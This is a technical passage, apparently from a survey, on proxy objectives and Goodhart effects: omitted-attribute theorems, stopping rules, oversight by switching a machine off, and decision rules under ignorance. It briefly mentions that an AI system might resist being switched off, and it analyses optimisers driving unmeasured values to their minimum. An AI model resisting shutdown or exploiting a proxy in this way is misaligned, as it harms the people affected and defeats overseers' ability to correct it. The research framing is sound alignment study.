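This set is compact for every number u if and only if, for every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy over fewer than L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the lower bound b_k is below B.

In this setting, *compact* means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction must exhaust the resources or reach states with utility below u. The set's definition doesn't include the lower bounds, which enter only through B.

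Compactness leads to harm because, for any utility level u, a continuous proxy reaches a maximum on the compact set of states worth at least u. If the lower bound on k is low enough, the machine can move from that maximum to a state with a lower k and more of an attribute in the proxy. This new state has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u, so any state that maximizes the proxy overall must be worth less than u.

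The converse is only an existence result. If compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a path that avoid the unlimited harm, but other proxies may still do badly.

Neth's main example shows how lopsided the exchange can become. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and the constraint is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The proxy is happiness alone. Neth gives both attributes a lower bound of 0, but the bound on beauty could be lower:

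| Lower bound on beauty | Happiness at the proxy's maximum | True utility there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Giving up 100 points of beauty adds less than 0.08 to happiness, and the machine makes the exchange anyway because beauty costs it nothing.

### A recommendation system with a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue A, the quality of users' engagement B, the diversity of the content C and the well-being of the community D. (From here on, C means diversity and not the constraint function.) True utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention sets a budget:

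$$U = A+B+C+D, \qquad A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2 \le 100.$$

Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose A + B as their proxy.

Suppose every attribute has a lower bound of 0 and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being. If it always moves in the direction that raises A + B fastest, it first spends the unused budget and then takes resources from C and D equally:

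| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimum is 20, so the utility loss is 5.9. The proxy is a good guide for most of its rise, since true utility falls below its starting level of 18 only in the last tenth, when A and B pass 6.68.

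Every pair of attributes gives the same result, because the four are interchangeable in this example. With J attributes in the proxy, the machine ends at a true utility of 10√J. Even with three of the four attributes included, this is only 17.3, which is lower than the utility at the start.

The example fits the model only because its lower bounds are 0. A sum of squares increases with each attribute as long as none is negative, but below zero the relation reverses, so lowering diversity from −1 to −2 would use more of the budget. If the lower bounds were −50, the machine would still stop at C = D = 0, and true utility would still end at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. It satisfies compactness, but the theorem's unlimited harm requires a constraint that increases everywhere, as Neth's does.

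### Averaging over the unmentioned attributes

The designers might try integrating out C and D instead of ignoring them. Suppose they assume that diversity and well-being always share the leftover budget equally. Each is then √((100 − A² − B²)/2), and the proxy becomes

$$V(A,B) = A+B+\sqrt{2\,(100-A^2-B^2)}.$$

This proxy, V, peaks at A = B = 5, where it equals 20. These are the optimal values of A and B, and 20 is the optimal utility. Theorem 1 no longer applies because V is not strictly increasing, since it falls when A and B rise above 5.

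But the machine gets the full 20 points for setting A and B to 5, whatever it does with the rest of the budget, so it gains nothing by keeping C and D up. If it sets C and D to 5, true utility is 20, and if it lets them fall to 0, true utility is 10. If it picked C and D at random, with every feasible pair equally likely, true utility would average about 16, less than the starting value of 18.

The assumption about the leftover budget would be harmless if someone else divided that budget. Suppose the machine controlled only A and B, and an editorial team always divided the remaining attention equally between diversity and well-being. The distribution of Y given X would then be the same under every policy, and the reduction would be exact. When the machine controls all four attributes, it can change the division that the assumption treats as fixed. The factory owner made the same mistake when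 she applied records from plants that had added machinery to a plant that had cut maintenance.

The cruder proxy has a better guarantee than the averaged one. For any given A and B, the worst case is that C and D are both 0, which leaves a true utility of A + B. Ignoring diversity and well-being therefore gives the same proxy as assuming the worst about them. Maximising it guarantees a true utility of at least 14.1, more than any other choice of A and B guarantees, while the averaged proxy guarantees only 10. Designers who started with 18 still end up worse off, because optimising the proxy drives C and D to 0.

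### Neth's conditions

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness does not capture when a proxy fails, partly because the condition is too weak. In his example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness leads to a true utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain if it starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases because it does not depend on the starting point or the actual lower bounds.

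Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that at least one lower bound has to be low enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* lists this as a second criterion alongside compactness, whereas *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier version, presents compactness as the key criterion for the same theorem.

He also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If no state can be worth less than 0, then the feasible states worth at least 0 are all the states that satisfy the constraint, and these extend downwards forever. Neth replaces x + y with

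$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state as x + y does, so the machine passes the same good states and ends in the same corner. Compactness holds for one and fails for the other. In a model without uncertainty, only the ranking determines whether the machine leaves the person better or worse off, so a condition for failure should not depend on more than that. Theorem 2 is still the right kind of result for someone who is asking about *unlimited* harm, which a utility with a floor rules out by definition.

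Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound when the proxy is maximised, so that state does not maximise true utility. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned attribute is now above its lower bound, and that reducing it to that bound would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to the other attributes. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy leaves true utility lower than it was at the start.

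In the happiness and beauty example, the best state has both attributes at about 3.32. Beauty is above zero there, so Minimal Balance holds from any starting point. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), where giving up all beauty can be an improvement.

These conditions correspond to the two measures of loss from the first section. Minimal Balance makes the ideal proxy loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual proxy loss positive:

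| Starting state | Utility at the start | At the proxy's maximum | Best possible | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty, (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| Happiness and beauty, (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Recommendation system, (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 | 14.14 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.86 |

In the first two rows, measuring and maximising true utility is better than maximising the proxy if measuring costs less than 2.40. But someone who starts at (3, 3) can keep a utility of 6 by doing nothing, so measuring is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.64. If measuring costs 3, the best option is to do nothing from (3, 3) but to maximise the proxy from (2, 2).

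If several states maximise the proxy, the loss depends on which one the machine selects, and Neth suggests considering the worst case. In that case, the averaged proxy for the recommendation system has an ideal loss of 10, compared with 5.86 for the proxy that omits diversity and well-being.

To support Minimal Balance, Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, where the best settlement would not leave everyone who lacks a representative with nothing. For Actual Balance, he describes a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing many more papers may justify making each one somewhat less significant, but no number of entirely insignificant papers would make up for the loss. This seems right for a department that is already doing reasonably well. Actual Balance is less convincing where resources are unused, as at (2, 2), because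 optimising even a crude proxy can put them to use.

Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for a loss of utility. The recommendation system satisfies this condition because a state with no diversity has a utility of at most 17.3, and the system starts at 18. If it had started at 17, the condition would fail, but utility would still fall to 14.1 because the system minimises both diversity and well-being.

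### Whether the model assumes its conclusion

The main objection to the model is that its assumptions already contain the result. A strictly increasing constraint means everything people value competes for the same resources, and the machine can set each attribute separately within that constraint. Given both assumptions, it is unsurprising that a machine takes resources from whatever its proxy omits.

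Many things that people value tend to rise and fall together. A machine also chooses actions rather than setting attributes directly, and one action may affect many attributes. Suppose the recommendation system had only two controls. One raises revenue and diversity by the same amount, and the other does the same for engagement quality and well-being, so that A = C and B = D. True utility is then exactly twice the proxy, which makes the reduction exact. With the same proxy and budget as before, maximising A + B now brings all four attributes to 5 and true utility to 20.

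This makes the theorems less worrying for weak systems, but it is less reassuring about strong ones. A more capable system might learn to raise revenue without diversity and engagement quality without well-being, and the utility loss would then go from zero to 5.86 with no change in the proxy. Any proxy that omits something may therefore be safe for some range of capabilities. Whether AI systems stay within that range depends on whether their proxies improve as quickly as their ability to raise some valued things without others. The model does not cover how these two rates compare.

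Neth points out that the proof of Theorem 1 needs the proxy to be strictly increasing, but doesn't need true utility to be. The theorem therefore covers proxies that people do not value for their own sake, such as step counts. But it implies that a woman who maximises her steps will end up with the worst possible health, which is true only if steps and health compete for resources throughout. That assumption fits poorly at first, since she bought the step counter because walking is good for her. It fits better once she has taken all the healthy walks she can and starts giving up sleep to add more steps. Neth suggests that this kind of trade-off explains why correlations vanish under optimisation.

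The results also describe only where the path ends. They don't show how soon the decline begins, and outside changes may prevent the machine from getting that far.

Some evidence comes from settings where the trade-off is not built in so directly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran many simulations in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, mixed them in different proportions to create proxies of varying accuracy, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, but it suggests that the pattern is common, though not inevitable.

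Gao and colleagues' language models followed the same curve. Their experiment is the closest empirical precedent for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which studies how overoptimisation limits achievable performance. The experiment supports the omitted-variable model only loosely, because its proxies were imperfect estimates of the whole gold score and did not omit a known part of it.

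Even so, the model is useful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had already warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this warning into theorems that hold for any optimisation method and any choice of attributes. The theorems rest on definite assumptions, so someone who doubts the conclusion in a particular case can check whether the attributes compete, how low the omitted ones can go, and how much would be lost if they fell that far. Adding the missing attributes may not be enough, since Cross and colleagues found that a proxy over all of them can still be catastrophic.

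### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest restricting what the machine may do to the unmentioned attributes. Let y₀ be their values at the start, and let the proxy be

$$V(x) = U(x, y_0).$$

Leaving the unobserved variables Y out of the proxy V fixes them at a reference value y₀. If the machine must also keep Y at y₀, then V equals the true utility U in every state it can reach, and the reduction is exact for the policies that meet this constraint. Under the constraint, the recommendation system would keep diversity and well-being at 6 and raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, for a true utility of 19.5.

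The restriction only preserves the starting levels of the unobserved attributes. If diversity and well-being had both started at 1, the machine would have raised the other two attributes to 7 and stopped at a total of 16. A higher total would require spending some of the budget on diversity and well-being, which the machine is not allowed to change.

Enforcing the restriction is a more serious problem. The designers left these attributes out because they could not measure them or did not think of them, so they can hardly check that each one stays the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Researchers working on limiting a system's impact try to avoid the difficulty by restricting changes to the world as a whole, without a list of what matters.

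Holding things fixed can also be the wrong aim. If the community's well-being would have improved on its own, a machine that has to keep it at 6 must work against the improvement. A 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, cited by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, would instead compare the world with how it would probably have been if the machine had never existed. That would let the improvement happen, but the designers would need a reliable prediction of the world without the machine.

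### Changing the proxy along the way

Designers usually revisit an objective after setting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore extend the model so that the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or turns the machine off.

Interaction alone guarantees nothing, because between two inspections the machine could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. To get the best guarantee that holds on every possible path, the person has to turn the machine off at once, for a gain of zero.

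They therefore add the assumption that the machine is *efficient*. It may take resources from unmentioned attributes, but it doesn't waste them: no other feasible state gives at least as high a proxy value while changing every attribute by no more, and at least one attribute by less. The person can then make progress if she knows the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is the extra utility per unit of resources spent on it. If C(s) again stands for the constraint function,

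$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

Suppose she builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and fixes the others at their current values in the formula. By Theorem 3, any efficient move that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, as long as the state is close enough to the starting state. This is because the machine can only shift resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

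In the recommendation system, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At (3, 3, 6, 6), this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement quality, and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so A + B was the right proxy at first. It stopped being right when all four attributes reached 5 and their sensitivities became equal. A person who checked often enough would have turned the machine off at that point.

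The improvement can stall before the optimum. For example, (4, 4, 4, 7.21) uses the whole budget and has a utility of 19.21. The first three attributes are equally sensitive there, so sensitivity doesn't distinguish any two of them from the third, and Theorem 3 gives no guarantee for a proxy with two attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining interaction with the restriction on unmentioned attributes. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the rest fixed. If U is concave, the constraint function is convex, and compactness holds, they prove that this process converges to an optimal state. From (4, 4, 4, 7.21), it takes three steps, provided the machine finishes each one:

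| Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) | 19.66 |
| A and B | (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 19.83 |
| C and D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Two of these steps require the proxy to include well-being, which the designers omitted because they could not measure it. Neth raises this objection, arguing that the method assumes the person can measure any attribute when its turn comes and knows how much each one contributes to true utility in every state. If she could do both, it is not clear why she would need a proxy. He also objects that the machine must hold the other attributes constant and that the proof relies on compactness.

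The method makes more sense if the designers can measure every attribute but can't put them all into one formula. A team that only has time to write an objective over two attributes could still review all four every month and decide which two to work on next. The method doesn't help with attributes that nobody can measure.

It also requires the machine to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond, and to let them change its proxy.

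### Stopping when things get worse

Neth considers a less demanding version, which he calls *chill optimization*. The person optimises the best proxy she can find and stops if true utility starts to fall. She then looks for a better proxy and begins again. She needs to know only whether the world is getting better or worse, not how good it is or which attributes matter most. In the recommendation system example, she would stop the machine just after the peak of 20. Chill optimization need not reach the optimum, and it may not improve on the starting point at all, because true utility can begin to fall immediately.

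It can be hard for designers to see even whether true utility is rising or falling. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each rise by 0.5 a month, and the designers' information about true utility is four months old. When both reach 7, true utility has dropped to 16, but the designers' latest figure is still the peak of 20. A month later, the machine has finished with true utility at 14.1, and the designers see their first decline, to 19.9. Facebook's changes to its ranking of posts took much longer than four months to show their full effect.

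When true utility falls, the proxy may not be the cause. A natural disaster could lower true utility while the machine is doing good, and stopping the machine would then add to the loss. Improvements from other causes could also hide damage the machine does. Neth also notes that organisations may have legal or institutional reasons to keep the machine running, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. He thinks this problem is easier to solve than finding the best proxy for every state.

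A designer could also limit optimisation in advance, as a quantilizer does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a related result: under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that optimises a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe. Limiting the system's capability to the right degree avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, but it is difficult to know what that degree is.

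Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that does not require observing true utility. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The expected reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction, and the difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions.

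At first, the machine moves straight towards higher proxy reward. When it reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and slide along the edge, and each turn may point it further away from the true reward. The designer supplies an angle θ and assumes that the true reward lies within θ of the proxy. If the machine's own direction is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy, at least one reward function within that range is now falling. The rule is to stop as soon as

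$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\times\text{length of the proxy's reward vector}.$$

The same geometry applies to the recommendation system. The proxy corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), which has length √2 and is at a 45° angle to the direction for true utility, (1, 1, 1, 1). The machine should therefore stop when its gain per unit of distance drops below √2 × sin 45°, which is 1. This rate is 1.41 while there is unused budget, 1.2 when the budget first runs out, and exactly 1 when all four attributes reach 5, so the rule stops the machine at that point, which is the optimum.

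The stopping rule usually stops too early because it protects against a decline in every reward function within the given angle of the proxy, and most of these might still be rising. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule always prevented the decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost less when the angle was small.

If the assumed angle is too small to include the true reward, the rule may give no protection. A designer who assumed 10° for the recommendation system would stop it at a true utility of 16.4, below where it started. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward if available. When the proxy includes J of L equally important attributes, the cosine of the angle is √(J/L), so the 45° figure depends on knowing that the proxy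 omits two of the four attributes and that all four matter equally.

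## Reductions that need no single distribution

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses no probabilities, only an angle within which the true reward must lie. Decision theorists have several other rules for people who can't say how likely each value of the unobserved variables is. These rules often lead to different choices, even in a decision as simple as the factory owner's. In some cases, though, nobody needs such a rule, because the same policy is best whatever the probabilities are.

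### When the probabilities make no difference

Suppose someone's preferences between gambles over X are the same at every value of Y. Keeney and Raiffa call this *utility independence* in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Two utility functions that express the same preferences over gambles can differ only in their starting point and their scale, so these are the only things that y can change. Her utility therefore has the form

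$$U(x,y) = f(y) + g(y)\,h(x), \qquad g(y) > 0.$$

If Y is also independent of X and has the same distribution under every policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] = \mathbb{E}[f(Y)] + \mathbb{E}[g(Y)]\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[h(X)].$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and E[g(Y)] is positive, so the policy with the highest expected h also has the highest expected true utility, which makes h an exact proxy. She doesn't have to know the distribution of Y, only that her choice doesn't affect it.

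For example, utility with constant absolute risk aversion can be written as −exp(−c(x+e)), where x is visible wealth and e is a hidden gain or loss. This factors into exp(−ce) times −exp(−cx). Log utility doesn't factor this way.

Independence matters whenever g varies. Suppose shortages happen half the time and double the value of the factory's high output from 10 to 20. A sturdy machine gives high output 60% of the time and a fast one 65% of the time. If shortages don't affect the machines, the fast one is better however common shortages are. But suppose the fast machine needs imported parts, so it gives high output 90% of the time normally and 40% of the time in a shortage. Its overall rate is still 65%, so it still scores higher on h, by 6.5 to 6. But its true expected utility is ½ × 9 + ½ × 8 = 8.5, compared with ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9 for the sturdy machine.

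### An unknown risk

The factory owner's additive utility satisfies utility independence, but her action changes the distribution of Y.

In the original calculation, adding machinery was worth 4 and cutting maintenance, with its 60% risk, was worth −3. Now suppose she has no idea how risky cutting maintenance is. If the risk is r, cutting maintenance is worth 9 − 20r, which is more than 4 when r is below 25%. She has to choose without knowing which side of 25% she is on, and the answer depends on the rule she uses:

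| Rule | Adding machinery | Cutting maintenance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" | 4 | −1 | Machinery |
| Equal probabilities for four kinds of safe plant and one unsafe kind | 4 | 5 | Cutting |
| Worst value of safety at each output level | −14 | −11 | Cutting |
| Worst case over a set of distributions | 3 | −11 | Machinery |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 6 | 16 | Machinery |

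### Equal probabilities

The oldest approach gives the same probability to every possibility that lacks one, then maximises expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls it the Laplace Rule. Its rationale is that the owner has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another. If she cuts maintenance, her plant will be either safe or unsafe, so the rule sets r to 0.5. Cutting maintenance is then worth 9 − 10 = −1, so she adds machinery instead.

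But suppose her inspector grades plants from A to E, and only E counts as unsafe. There are now five possibilities, so r is 0.2, and cutting maintenance is worth 9 − 4 = 5. She cuts maintenance, although nothing about the plant has changed.

The economist Ken Binmore considers this dependence on description fatal to the rule. Gustafsson answers that every plausible rule has the same defect. His proof uses three options and two states of the world, one of which someone has divided into two halves:

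| Option | State 1 | State 2, first half | State 2, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the division, A gives 2 or 1 and B gives 1 or 2, so a person with no idea which state is more likely should be indifferent between them. If dividing a state makes no difference, she should still be indifferent afterwards. She should also be indifferent between B and C, because swapping state 1 with the second half of state 2 turns B into C. So she should be indifferent between A and C, even though C is never worse than A and is better in one state.

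At least one of these conditions has to be given up. Gustafsson would give up the principle that dividing a state makes no difference. A rule that ranks options only by their worst outcome gives up the preference for C over A, since the worst outcome of both is 1. Adding that preference as a tie-breaker doesn't help, because A would then tie with B, and B with C, while C would beat A.

So the owner can't solve her problem just by switching rules, and she still doesn't know whether to count two possibilities or five. Gustafsson tentatively suggests treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably make the number of states very large.

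Another reply is that people seldom know nothing at all. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed considering every distribution that fits what a person does know, and choosing the one with the highest *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With no information this gives equal probabilities again. But suppose an insurer tells the owner that plants without maintenance get an average grade of D. The maximum-entropy distribution then makes each grade about 1.76 times as likely as the one above it. Grade E gets a probability of 46%, cutting maintenance is worth about −0.2, and she adds machinery.

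The maximum-entropy method still depends on the inspector's list of possibilities, though less than assigning equal probabilities does. If she divided each of the four safe grades in two, the maximum-entropy risk would fall from 46% to 39%, which doesn't change her choice. Under equal probabilities, the risk would fall from 20% to 11%. With enough subdivisions, the maximum-entropy risk would also approach zero, so the insurer's figure helps her only if her list is reasonable.

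### Assuming the worst

The statistician Abraham Wald thought it reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". In the factory, the worst value of Y is an unsafe plant. This makes high output worth −10 and low output worth −20, and the two actions score

$$\text{add machinery: } 0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times (-20) = -14$$

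$$\text{cut maintenance: } 0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (-20) = -11.$$

So the most pessimistic rule selects the action that might be far more dangerous. It scores each action as if the plant will be unsafe whatever the owner does, so both actions lose 20 and differ only in output. The owner knows that adding machinery seldom makes a plant unsafe, but the rule doesn't use this knowledge.

Assuming the worst made more sense for the recommendation system with a budget than it does for a plant owner who adds machinery. The system could drive the omitted attributes to zero whatever it did with the others, but the owner would end up with an unsafe plant only through bad luck.

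The usual objection to Wald's rule is that it is too cautious. It ranks a certain gain of 1 above an action that yields either 0 or 100, and would still do so if the 100 became a million. That caution would make sense against an opponent who wanted the decision maker to lose, but nature has no such aim. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studies rules for decisions of this kind axiomatically.

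### The worst case over a set of distributions

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, apply the worst case to probabilities instead of outcomes. A person has a set C of distributions that she considers possible. She works out an action's expected utility under each and judges the action by the lowest:

$$\min_{P \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_P[U]$$

Suppose the owner thinks that adding machinery carries a risk of between 5% and 15%, while cutting maintenance could carry any risk from 0 to 1. The minimums are

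$$\text{add machinery: } 6 - 20 \times 0.15 = 3$$

$$\text{cut maintenance: } 9 - 20 \times 1 = -11,$$

and she adds machinery.

This works because each action has its own range of risks. If she used a set of distributions to build a proxy over output alone, and allowed any risk from 0 to 1 at each output level, she would again get −10 for high output and −20 for low, and would cut maintenance. She has to specify her uncertainty about risk separately for each action, and an exact average had to include the actions for the same reason.

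The case for using a set of distributions starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if they draw a chosen colour from the first urn to the same bet on the second, whichever colour is chosen. No single distribution fits these preferences, because both colours in the second urn would need a probability below one half. A set of distributions fits them if people rank bets by their worst-case expected value. For example, if black's share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour from the second urn has a worst-case expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the first.

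The independence axiom of standard expected utility theory rules this out. If a person is indifferent between two bets, the axiom requires her to stay indifferent when each is mixed with the same third bet. But if she tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the second urn, she wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore worth $50 to her, although either bet alone is worth $30. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore apply the axiom only to mixtures with something that has the same value in every state, which can't serve as a hedge. They also assume *uncertainty aversion*, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

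They prove that these two axioms, together with standard ones such as transitivity and continuity, hold exactly when a person maximises her minimum expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Unless she is indifferent between all her options, her preferences determine that set uniquely.

This tells an onlooker how to infer a set of distributions from someone's choices, but it doesn't help a designer who has to write one down. The owner, at least, doesn't have to defend every distribution in the set. Cutting maintenance beats the guaranteed 3 from machinery only if its highest possible risk is below 30%, so only the upper end matters. A quantilizer also limits unknown costs without a distribution over them, but it needs a trusted distribution over actions.

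The rule can still be too cautious. If the risk of cutting maintenance were between 0 and 31%, the minimum value of cutting it would be 2.8, and she would choose machinery instead. At the midpoint of the two ranges, cutting maintenance would be worth 5.9 and machinery only 4. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested averaging the worst and best cases with fixed weights, though somebody then has to justify the weights. If the risk could again be anything from 0 to 100%, she would cut maintenance only if the worst case had a weight below 22%.

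### Regret

A defender of caution could point out that the owner's two possible mistakes differ in size. If she adds machinery, the most she can lose by comparison with the other action is 9 − 3 = 6, which happens if cutting maintenance is perfectly safe and machinery has its highest risk. If she cuts maintenance, she can lose as much as 5 − (−11) = 16. Savage's rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) is to choose the action with the smallest maximum *regret*:

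$$\text{maximum regret of } a = \max_{P \in C}\left[\max_{b}\,\mathbb{E}_P[U \mid b] - \mathbb{E}_P[U \mid a]\right]$$

She adds machinery, as under the previous rule.

The rationale is that only differences between actions should matter. Suppose the government promised the owner a bonus if demand for her product turned out to be high, whatever she did. The bonus seems to give her no reason to change her decision. It leaves every regret unchanged, but it can change which action has the best worst case.

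Minimax regret is often less cautious than Wald's rule. When the risk of cutting maintenance is at most 31%, cutting has a maximum regret of 5 − 2.8 = 2.2, compared with 6 for machinery, so she cuts maintenance. With two actions whose ranges are unrelated, the rule always picks the one with the higher midpoint. With a risk of 0 to 1, the midpoints are 4 and −1, the same as under equal probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". But the inspector's grades can't reverse this choice, because the rule uses only the ends of the ranges.

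The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an option nobody takes can change the choice between two others. Suppose the plant is either sturdy or fragile. Adding machinery is worth 4 in both cases. Cutting maintenance is worth 9 in a sturdy plant, where it is safe, but 0 in a fragile one, which it makes unsafe 45% of the time. Then a builder offers to rebuild the plant, which would be worth 6 if it is fragile but −1 if it is sturdy.

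| Action | Sturdy | Fragile | Maximum regret before the offer | Maximum regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add machinery | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cut maintenance | 9 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Rebuild | −1 | 6 | – | 10 |

She cuts maintenance before the offer, but after it she turns the builder down and adds machinery instead. Comparing actions only in pairs would avoid this, but the resulting preferences can form a cycle. If three actions are worth (0, 2, 3), (3, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 0) in three states, the second has less regret than the first, the third has less than the second, and the first has less than the third.

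Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses the reversals behind this objection to identify when a person perceives ambiguity. And if she cares how far she falls short of what she could have had, the builder's offer is relevant. This seems a fair defence of a person choosing from a fixed list of options. It is weaker for an AI system that helps draw up the list, since the system could change the decision by proposing something nobody would accept.

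### Learning from evidence

Another problem with sets of distributions, for both worst-case and regret objectives, is that people who update each distribution separately do not always learn as they should (Halpern and Leung, 2013, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*).

Suppose the owner finds records of 20 similar plants that cut maintenance, only two of which were unsafe. Her set contains one distribution for each value of r, and each still predicts its own r for the next plant. The records rule out only risks of exactly 0 or 1. If machinery's risk is 10%, the maximum regrets are still practically 5 for adding machinery and 15 for cutting maintenance. She will keep adding machinery however many safe plants she sees, as long as the records include at least one unsafe plant.

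Halpern and Leung give each distribution a weight based on how well it predicted the evidence, and multiply its regret by that weight. The best-supported risk, 10%, gets a weight of 1, a risk of 30% gets about 0.1, and a risk near 100% gets a weight near 0. The highest weighted regret is about 3.2 for adding machinery and 0.1 for cutting maintenance, so she cuts maintenance. She can learn from the evidence this way without committing to a single prior over r, though she still compares the options by their largest weighted regret rather than an average.

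### Bounds from a partly known link

Designers may know roughly how often a proxy and a goal agree without knowing the full distribution. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show what can follow from this when predicting what an AI system will do in new conditions. The system may have learned to pursue something other than the utility its designers measure.

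The paper's example is a system that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. The system will now treat patients who all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Two causal models can fit the training data perfectly and still disagree about these patients. In one, 20% do well on A and 80% on B, while in the other, 80% do well on A and 40% on B. Someone who doesn't know which model the system uses can't tell which treatment it will choose.

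Let Δ be the expected utility of B minus that of A, according to the system's own model. The onlooker can rule out A only if the lowest possible value of Δ is above zero. If the system pursues measured health and its model correctly predicts each treatment's effects in training, the lowest possible value is −0.4.

Now suppose the system pursues its own notion of health. The onlooker knows only that when measured health is good, the system also counts it as good with probability at least α. For patients who already had the fixed blood pressure, the second drug changes nothing. In training, 40% of those on B had both that blood pressure and good measured health, so B must be worth at least 0.4α to the system. A can be worth at most 1. Therefore

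$$\Delta \ge 0.4\,\alpha - 1.$$

With α = 0.9 this gives −0.64, and with α = 0 it gives −1, which is no information at all.

A bound of this form can't rule out A even if α is 1, because it doesn't limit how often the system counts a patient as healthy when the measurement disagrees. A might therefore still be worth the full 1. To rule it out, the onlooker would also need a limit on that kind of disagreement. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the system learns that some part of its environment has changed, but not how, past behaviour alone can never rule out a decision.

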